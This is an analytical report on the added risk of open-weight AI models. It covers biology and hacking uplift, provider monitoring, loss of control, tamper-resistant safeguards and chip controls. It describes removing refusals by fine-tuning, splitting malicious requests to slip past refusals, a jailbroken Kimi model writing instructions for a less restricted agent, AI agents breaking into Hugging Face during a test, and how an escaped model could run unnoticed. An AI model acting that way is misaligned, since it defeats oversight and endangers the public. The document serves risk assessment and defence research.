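To measure the effect of publishing models, testers could compare China's best hosted models with its best downloadable ones. If the hosted models keep pace with American models while the downloadable ones fall behind, then publication had been shortening the time that capabilities stayed with their first developers. If both fall behind together, chips or distillation are more likely causes.

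## How much danger a private copy adds

Once a rival publishes a model as capable as one that another company was holding back, anyone with suitable hardware can have a private copy. The danger this adds depends on what the owner would have used instead. A rough formula for marginal risk is

added harm = (A₁ × s₁ − A₀ × s₀) × D

A₁ is the number of people who attempt something harmful with a private copy, and s₁ is the share who succeed. A₀ and s₀ are the same figures for whatever people would otherwise have used, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt.

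In an invented example, 100 people try an attack with a hosted model and 5% succeed. A private copy is slightly more helpful, so 6% of its users succeed, but 150 people try because no company records what they do. Successful attacks rise from five to nine, whereas they would have risen only to six if attempts had stayed at 100. Tests of a model's abilities help to estimate the success rate with a private copy, s₁, but not the number of attempts, A₁.

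### Choosing the comparison

Z.AI's GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The entries below follow from AISI's hacking tests of July:

| Alternative | What a private copy of GLM-5.2 adds for an attacker |
|---|---|
| No AI model | The ability to carry out about a third of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without help |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model about two months older | Roughly three months of frontier progress on short hacking tasks, at a higher price |
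| Claude Opus 4.6, a monitored service | No extra skill, but a lower price, and no company that can watch or ban the user |

On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model can reasonably compare it with the open models already available, because nobody can withdraw those. A government deciding whether companies may publish powerful models at all needs to compare open weights with hosted services. A hospital has to prepare for the total danger from attacks, however little the latest release added to it.

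Researchers often lack the data for any of these comparisons. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that people need to agree on what an attacker could do without the model, which is often hard to establish. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

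The best experiment on biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with ordinary internet access as help for novices. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, had almost no laboratory experience. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Each person worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

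Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues had decided beforehand to judge the result by three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models may have helped with one task, growing human cells, which 68.8% of people with models completed, compared with 55.3% of those without.

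People with models also tended to get further before they failed. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was about 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

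The trial was too small to be conclusive because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is fairly good evidence against a threefold effect but weak evidence against a twofold one.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

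n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people per group. Comparing a monitored service with a private copy would require a third group, bringing the total to more than 950 people, about six times as many as this trial had.

The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because laboratory work is easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check for this.

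The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous biology questions, were off during the trial, so participants used the models more as they would a private copy than an ordinary hosted service. If Epoch AI's estimate of a 6-to-12-month lag holds for biology, a gaming computer could run models about as good as these by mid-2026 or soon after. The trial therefore offers a reasonable first guess at how much such a computer would help a beginner, but it is a poor guide to how much Kimi K3 or the best closed models of late 2026 would help. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

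A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided. But a determined attacker could study at home, which participants were not allowed to do. The trial also doesn't show how much a model helps a trained biologist, who can recognise its mistakes and ask better questions.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested what a capable group could do with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an adversary with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The test therefore applies to a well-funded group rather than a beginner with a gaming card. Such a card could not hold the larger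 model anyway, because its roughly 120 billion parameters take up about 60 GB at 4 bits per weight.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In separate biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed a "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) similarly reports that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

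OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to publish, but one flaw in the comparison probably worked against the company. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and may have overstated what gpt-oss added. A more important limitation is that the biology tests used written questions, and models that score well on such questions did little to help the beginners in Boston.

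The conclusion is now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and the baseline have improved. Thinking Machines did a similar test in July 2026 and also found that its model Inkling added little to what was already available. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, and anyone who owns a copy can get around them anyway. CAISI's finding does not establish how much the model's answers would help someone in a laboratory.

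Newer models may help more. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models score up to 60% above its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions and are increasingly able to support people during laboratory work. This support might address the practical problems that stopped most of the Boston participants, but only another trial can show whether it does.

### Hacking

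Evidence about hacking is more direct, because testers can have a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2 had stalled after about 11 steps. But the testers had already given K3 access to the network, which was deliberately vulnerable.

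*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated K3 well below the newest frontier models. K3 produced no complete exploits for a set of 41 browser flaws, while leading American models produced 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. A few weeks later, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which wrote complete exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

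Criminals and spies already use open-weight models. Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but says DeepSeek's models are popular because they are cheap and have weak safeguards. The increase may have other causes too. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

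In another case, a Chinese hacker sent instructions over Telegram to an AI agent based on a DeepSeek model and left it to choose targets and attack them. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that none of these automated attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three. The agent saved the hacker a lot of work choosing targets, so even a model that can't complete an attack may increase the number of attempts.

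DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so an attack with one of its models does not necessarily involve a private copy. The clearest case of a privately run model in a harmful project is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes a Chinese military researcher who built software for planning attacks on air defences, with targets in Taiwan, and connected it to a model on an internal network. Anthropic found out because the researcher was also using Claude. In the break-in at Hugging Face, only the defenders are known to have used a privately run model.

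Few attacks with private copies have been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a private copy leaves no records with a provider. Investigators discovered the Telegram operation only because the agent had accidentally exposed the hacker's own files.

Monitored services have helped attackers too, which reduces the extra danger from a private copy. According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations. Criminals stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, and one attacker used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks. Anthropic eventually disrupted all of these operations, but often after the damage was done. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no attacks that used its stronger Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards.

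### What a provider can see

Anthropic's report also includes five cases of biological research that it considered potentially dangerous:

| Research | What Anthropic's safeguards did | What would change with a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests, which prompted an investigation | The requests would go through, and nobody would investigate |
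| Plans to study how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | The researcher could use any model their hardware could run |
| A grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Allowed Opus 5 to draft it in about an hour | The help might be similar, but no provider could notice the account |
| Two projects on venoms and toxins | Allowed most of the work | The same |

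Anthropic does not claim that any of these researchers meant harm. The same work could lead to vaccines or painkillers, and the company judged that its models' help with bird flu was mostly clerical. It became suspicious partly because the users had hidden their locations and identities, and some had links to military or state programmes.

In the last three cases, the filter let the work through, largely because it was designed to stop beginners from making known weapons. Anthropic recognised a possible danger only by looking at who was asking and what else they had asked. Even a private copy that refused perfectly would lack this review, because a model on someone's own computer can't check an account against a network of other accounts.

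Hosting did not give Anthropic full control either. The grant application on the mosquito-borne virus came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform used a service that keeps no record of users' conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and began sending biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Someone who can get around a ban this way already has part of the freedom that a private copy would give them.

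After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still look for indirect signs of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models and checking the altered versions that people upload. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that a developer can slow the spread of a dangerous model by ending downloads and offering a safer replacement. None of these measures identifies a person misusing a copy at home.

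Nobody outside the companies knows how much misuse their monitoring catches. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers every kind of violation and leaves out the users the company missed. In one case involving Iranian malware, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. That refusal rate covers only one user's most obvious requests, and the overall detection rate could be much lower.

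If equally many people would attempt the same attack either way, a private copy adds

A × s × b

successful attacks, where A is the number of attempts, s is the success rate without monitoring, and b is the share of those successes that monitoring would prevent. With 100 attempts and a success rate of 10%, a private copy adds one successful attack if b is 10%, but nine if b is 90%. A provider that claims its monitoring works well is therefore also claiming that private copies are more dangerous.

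Companies could estimate what share of misuse they detect by having testers pose as attackers, or by comparing two separate ways of finding it. Suppose automated filters find 60 dangerous accounts, human investigators find 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The filters found half of the accounts the investigators found, so they probably found about half of all dangerous accounts, which would make the total about 120. Together the two methods found 80, so about 40 escaped both. This works only if the methods are independent. If both miss the same careful users, the true number is higher.

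### Loss of control

A private copy might also be more dangerous because the model could act against its owner's wishes. Tse and colleagues see "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes this risk worse, but say they will add it to their framework if such evidence appears. Z.AI, a co-author, has a commercial interest in this judgement.

The opposing argument is that more private machines give a runaway system more places to run. A closed model that tried to escape its developer's control would first have to get its weights out of the data centre. An open-weight model's files are already on public servers, so it would need only a computer with enough memory and a way to start itself there. Its developer couldn't shut it down, and the computer's owner might not notice it was running.

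The argument is coherent, but publishing weights mainly removes the first obstacle, since the private machines exist either way and a closed model that escaped could use them too. K3 is so large that it needs a cluster of data-centre chips, whose operator would probably notice an unexpected load. A model small enough to spread across gaming computers is likely to be weaker, and so less able to avoid detection.

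There is little direct evidence for the argument. The security company Mindgard got an earlier Kimi model to ignore its restrictions, and the model then wrote instructions for an assistant with even fewer. One of Mindgard's researchers said that such an agent could theoretically create "a swarm of self-improving jailbroken agents", CBS News reports. But a person deliberately started the process, and the model did not copy itself to another machine or resist an attempt to stop it, so the experiment is better evidence about misuse than about loss of control.

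In the most serious known incident of 2026, agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into Hugging Face during a test. This supports Tse and colleagues up to a point, since keeping the weights private did not keep the agents under control. However, closed developers have the strongest models, and they have teams that investigate what went wrong. If a home user's agent did something similar on a smaller scale, the incident might never appear in a public report.

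### Ranking the evidence

These domains run from the strongest evidence that private copies add danger to the weakest:

| Domain | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Open-weight models complete realistic tests, and attackers already use them | Few confirmed attacks with a privately run model |
| Biology | One randomised trial, written tests and five cases of worrying research | No laboratory trial with 2026 models, and none that compares private copies with monitored services |
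| Loss of control | A plausible argument and one loosely related experiment | No known case in which publishing weights made control harder |

The ranking would be quite different if it were based on the worst possible harm. If 100 beginners had the Boston laboratory and its materials, about seven would complete the core tasks with only the internet. With mid-2025 models, the interval runs from about five to 15. That uncertainty would matter little for most kinds of fraud, where banks and police can measure the losses and respond. But if the tasks led to a pandemic virus instead of a harmless one, even one additional success could be catastrophic, so governments can't wait for real cases to narrow the estimate.

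## Whether safeguards can survive download

A private copy would be less dangerous if the weights contained a protection that the owner could not remove. A developer could then publish a model's extensive knowledge of ordinary biology without its knowledge of dangerous viruses, so openness and safety would conflict much less. Nobody has yet shown that such a protection can hold against a determined attacker, but some methods make dangerous knowledge much harder to restore than others.

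### Why refusals are easy to remove

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off any separate filters the developer publishes with it, though UK AISI still considers such filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated users.

Fine-tuning can easily remove trained refusals because they are added late, after the model has acquired most of its knowledge in pretraining from trillions of tokens of text. Safety training mostly teaches the model when to refuse and leaves that knowledge in place. As few as ten harmful examples can undo this training, according to earlier research cited in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

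People do this routinely. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, put the number of models on Hugging Face under the labels "uncensored" and "abliterated" at about 7,000. Both words describe models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Many are presumably variants of the same few originals. OpenAI's gpt-oss alone has hundreds of abliterated versions, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

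Safeguards designed to last have done little better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had such safeguards. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means full and convincing help. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, since a less capable model is of little use to a criminal. For every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter.

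Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the refusals. A company that adapts a model for customer service may therefore remove some of the model's safeguards without noticing.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something, removing its refusals cannot expose it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology, and their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. A gentler version used a small classifier late in training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

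The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one type of question about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of text and 10,000 training steps, each adjusting the weights after a small batch. The models substantially resisted this, for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

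The attack was still cheap in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. It would also be cheap on larger models. Training a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion activated parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a 50,000th of the EU's threshold.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The datasets they used, on biology and other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make, including the matching tests. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That would stop most individuals, but only one group has to pay, because it can upload the retrained model for everyone else.

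Two projects in 2026 improved on this method, both using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Models can learn from such small fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

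Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. It predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with 1/30 when whole documents were filtered instead. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger.

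The 7,000-fold figure measures how little the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach the model later. The filtered model was about 10 times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as one treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also suppressed the knowledge during training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make each text more likely. Between ordinary steps on filtered text, they took steps in the opposite direction to make the model worse at medicine. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to an unfiltered model's level on medical papers. Stronger suppression reduced the model's other knowledge somewhat, but this trade-off improved as models grew.

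The inventors of each method ran these tests on small models. Hossain and colleagues left filtering out of their stress test. The evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found filtering did little for gpt-oss. Developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders can't tell whether the problem was filtering itself or the way OpenAI did it.

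### Removing knowledge after training

Developers have to filter training data before an expensive training run. A developer that discovers a danger in a finished model would prefer to delete the knowledge behind it, a process researchers call *unlearning*.

A leading method, circuit breaking, adds small sets of new weights that scramble the model's internal values when it processes dangerous text and leave them almost unchanged when it processes harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model. Before any tampering, it suppressed dangerous biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, with little harm to general skills. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, not chosen for their biology content, quickly made it ineffective.

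This is probably because unlearning changes how a model reaches the knowledge more than it changes the knowledge itself. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath, and a little more training removes that wrapper.

Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In their review, Casper and colleagues found that the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The defences that lasted longer usually damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency.

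Unlearning may work better if the developer plans for it from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in particular weights, which the developer then deletes. Relearning the subject took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict data filtering. When the comparison controlled for general knowledge, the method performed more like a weaker filter. A developer could presumably keep the complete model for vetted users and publish the reduced one, without a second training run.

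### Training a model to resist later changes

Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the refusals permanent. During safety training, the developer repeatedly attacks its own model and then trains it to stay safe under the attack. A method called PATCHER, introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps. It records how far the attack moved the weights, and then trains the original to reduce

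loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the change that the attack made, and L for how poorly the model gives safe answers. With α set to 0.5, the training gives equal importance to the model before and after the attack. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times. Because it reuses each δ for 1,000 training steps, it can run longer practice attacks than earlier methods could.

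The main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and an attack of 2,000 training steps, in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. Afterwards, the defended model gave harmful answers to 18.2% of a standard set of requests, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. It learned school mathematics about as well as before, but the defence more than doubled the time needed for safety training.

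The protection depended heavily on which harmful examples the attacker used. With one unfamiliar set, the figure was 71.4%, hardly better than the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Attackers choose their own examples, so the worst result matters more than the best.

The results for TAR, an earlier method of this kind, are a reason to wait for independent tests of PATCHER. When Hossain and colleagues attacked a TAR model published by its developers, the worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than for the undefended model. But the TAR model's score on the general test had already fallen from about 45% to 18% before the attack. In the tests of PATCHER, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training.

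Hossain and colleagues did find that one such defence, Booster, helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data on an 8-billion-parameter model. After they tuned it, Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could protect a business that fine-tunes a model on carelessly collected data, but it would not stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

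| Approach | Largest model in the best test | Hostile fine-tuning it withstood | Cost to useful skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 6.9 billion parameters | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps | None found on general tests |
| Unlearning by circuit breaking | 6.9 billion parameters | Several hundred steps at best for methods of this kind | Small |
| Training to resist changes (PATCHER) | 1.5 billion parameters in the main test | 2,000 steps with familiar data; little protection with some unfamiliar data | Little measured |

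### Supplying the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. But no model, even with both defences, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

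It is unclear how much this matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can search for it without the model. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own fields better than novices do and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models. The beginners in the Boston laboratory trial often failed to notice their models' mistakes. A model given one paper but lacking background knowledge might make more mistakes, in which case filtering would still have some value even when the documents are public.

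Filtering also does nothing about equally capable unfiltered models from other developers, which attackers can use instead.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Filtering works best on knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the training text. The details of a particular virus, for example, appear in a limited number of papers, and a model can write letters or summarise contracts without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering is more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Removing toxic text does not reliably stop a model from producing it, probably because writing it takes no special knowledge.

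Hacking has no clear boundary between what attackers need to know and what defenders need to know. To repair a program that lets outsiders write to the wrong part of its memory, a model has to recognise the mistake and understand what an intruder could do with it. An attacker needs the same understanding. A developer could remove ready-made attack code from the training data, but a model that is good at programming might work out much of the rest. If the developer also removed everything about software flaws, the model would write worse code and be less useful to defenders. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive from defensive cyber skills as an open question.

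So filtering, the best method, helps least against cyberattacks, where the evidence of danger from private copies is strongest. GLM-5.3's exploits probably draw on the same skills that make it a good programmer. Filtering is better suited to biology, where the worst possible harm is also much larger. Researchers who need the missing knowledge would have to supply it themselves or use a hosted model that gives it to vetted users.

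### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues' review, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, lists 16 open problems. Its two lead authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, so the review is not an independent assessment of filtering, but they are frank about what they don't know.

One problem is that filtering is hard to scale up. A filter has to work in many languages and on images as well as text, and its mistakes may become apparent only at the end of a long training run. Larger models may also learn more from whatever the filter misses, or infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger, but their largest model was less than a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.

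Testing is another weakness. Researchers mostly attack a model by fine-tuning it, but an attacker could also merge it with another model, cut parts out of it or distil it into a new one. The review identified only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests with hostile fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such tests for Inkling.

The review also considers publishing only part of a model. A developer could release most of the layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so users would need its cooperation to run the model. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how much a developer would have to hold back from a large model. The constant exchange with the server also slows the model down. Encrypting the published weights would avoid the reconstruction problem, but current methods can handle only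 models with tens of millions of parameters.

Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers can ever make safeguards resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier. An attacker with enough data and training can undo any safeguard in the weights, so the practical aim is to make this too expensive.

### A test that would justify publication

How expensive is enough depends on the attacker's alternatives. A reasonable rule is to publish only if

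R ≥ E

where R is the lowest cost of getting the dangerous ability from the published weights, and E is the lowest cost of getting it in any other way, such as altering an existing open model or training a new one.

In an invented example, the cheapest existing way to get a certain ability costs $2 million. An attacker could get it from the new model for $500 without a safeguard, and filtering raises this to $50,000. Although the filter makes the attack 100 times as expensive, the developer should still keep the weights private, because publishing them would cut the current cost of the ability by a factor of 40. If filtering raised the cost to $3 million, publication would add little danger.

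To estimate R, the developer would give the weights to outside testers with a budget of E, expert help and good data. The testers should be allowed to retrain the model, supply documents and connect search tools, all at the same time. They should measure success on practical work, such as a laboratory trial with harmless materials, because multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack. UK AISI calls testing after hostile fine-tuning "a crucial step" before an open release.

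The testers also need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. If neither model can do the task, the test doesn't show whether the safeguard works. Training a second frontier model for this purpose would require another full training run, so developers would more realistically train pairs at several smaller sizes and check whether the resistance keeps growing with model size.

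Test results would justify publication if the unfiltered twin clearly exceeds what attackers can already get and the published version does not, even after the testers have spent the whole budget. R would still be only an estimate. Someone may later find a cheaper attack, and the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. For a capability that could start a pandemic, the developer should therefore require R to exceed E by a wide margin.

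None of these experiments comes close to meeting this standard. The models in *Deep Ignorance* failed against the combined attack, and the computing for their longest retraining cost roughly $100. If Glarou and Jaggi's twentyfold improvement carried over, the computing would cost about $2,000, and the attacker would also have to pay for any data. Developers should still filter dangerous biology out of training data, because filtering costs little and forces an attacker to find good data. But filtering would not yet justify publishing a model that had otherwise failed its biology tests, and no comparable method exists for hacking.

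## Whether chip controls can reach computers people already own

A determined owner can undo any safeguard in a downloaded model's weights, so the only remaining way to control what a private copy does is through hardware. Chip controls can slow training, but running a trained model takes far fewer chips. Gomes points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them.

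### How little computing some harms need

*Small models, big threats*, a RAND position paper (Prateek Puri, 2026), estimates how much computing an attacker needs to cause harm with small open models (those with fewer than 30 billion parameters).

He first checked how quickly small models are improving. He downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that beat a given score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

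That score is modest, since the best model on the leaderboard reached 52%. Puri also accepts that developers may have tuned models to these tests. The tenfold fall is therefore weak evidence about how soon a model as capable as Kimi K3 will fit on a gaming card.

Puri then simulated four kinds of campaign, using real cases to set their size:

| Campaign | Real case | What the attacker's models produce |
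|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Criminals who impersonated staff at the company Ubiquiti in 2015 and took over $46 million | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone calls that imitate a relative in trouble | A spoken reply within one or two seconds |
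| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude pictures | About 100,000 images in one to three months |

He ran popular small models on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and measured the operations and memory traffic needed for each email, image or sentence. The speed an attacker needs is roughly

operations per second = number of items × operations per item ÷ seconds available

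Voice cloning produces very little output in total, but it needs a fast chip because the victim is waiting for an answer. Puri repeated the calculation many times with different model sizes, text lengths and deadlines. He then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for extra work such as researching victims online.

Much of the estimated range for each campaign was within the capacity of a single V100 or of an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri says an attacker could buy ten on eBay for a few thousand dollars, and neither chip was under export controls when he wrote.

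A gaming graphics card could write the posts for the disinformation campaign. At its largest, the campaign needs 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per weight, so an RTX 5090 can run it at about 120 tokens a second and would finish in roughly a day, compared with the two weeks over which the real accounts posted.

### What the simulation leaves out

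Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough to carry out the campaigns. He cites an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters was about as politically persuasive as many larger ones, and another in which people recognised fake faces from a small image model only about 60% of the time. His evidence on fraudulent emails is less direct because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri reasons that several small open models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a ranking based on users' votes.

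The simulation also covers only the models' work. In the email campaign, the attacker already controls company email accounts, which is probably the hard part. A disinformation campaign needs thousands of social media accounts, and a fraudster needs a way to receive the money. Banks and platforms can intervene at these points even if nobody controls the chips.

Puri's simulated campaigns do not include hacking or biological attacks, the two dangers that most concern advocates of containment. Computing power matters more for long cyberattacks. One attempt to attack AISI's simulated network can use up to ten times as many tokens as the whole disinformation campaign, and processing them could take a single gaming card many days. Puri has good evidence that chip controls cannot stop repetitive fraud that needs little computing, but his results do not apply to every attack.

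### Why a lower threshold would stop ordinary users first

A government could respond by lowering its compute thresholds until they covered these campaigns. Puri tested this idea by estimating the computing that five ordinary jobs need:

| Job | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day of email for a company of 1,000 people | 100 to 1,000 |
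| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 1 million to 10 million |

He claims that each job needs more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. If so, any threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop all five jobs.

His own figures do not support the claim for the two smallest jobs. Writing text takes about

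operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

so the disinformation campaign needs between 10,000 trillion operations (50,000 posts of 50 tokens from a 2-billion-parameter model) and 600,000 trillion (100,000 posts of 100 tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model). That is far more than the table gives for the call centre or the email filter. Part of the gap comes from a slip in Puri's arithmetic. He describes 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each, which makes 10 million tokens, but he counts only 800,000. With the correct total, the email filter needs about 10,000 trillion operations, the same as the smallest version of the campaign.

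The policy conclusion holds in a weaker form. Harmful and ordinary uses need overlapping amounts of computing, so no threshold separates them. A threshold low enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also stop a university laboratory studying proteins and an online shop training a recommendation system.

A threshold for chips has the same problem. On the scale that American export rules use, a V100 scores about 2,000, while the RTX 4070 Super, a gaming card that Nvidia launched at $599 in 2024, scores about 2,300. A rule that restricted every chip as capable as a V100 would cover a large part of the market for gaming cards. Even MIRI's proposed treaty would allow a private owner an undeclared cluster equivalent to 16 H100 chips, which is more than ten times the computing power of Puri's ten V100s.

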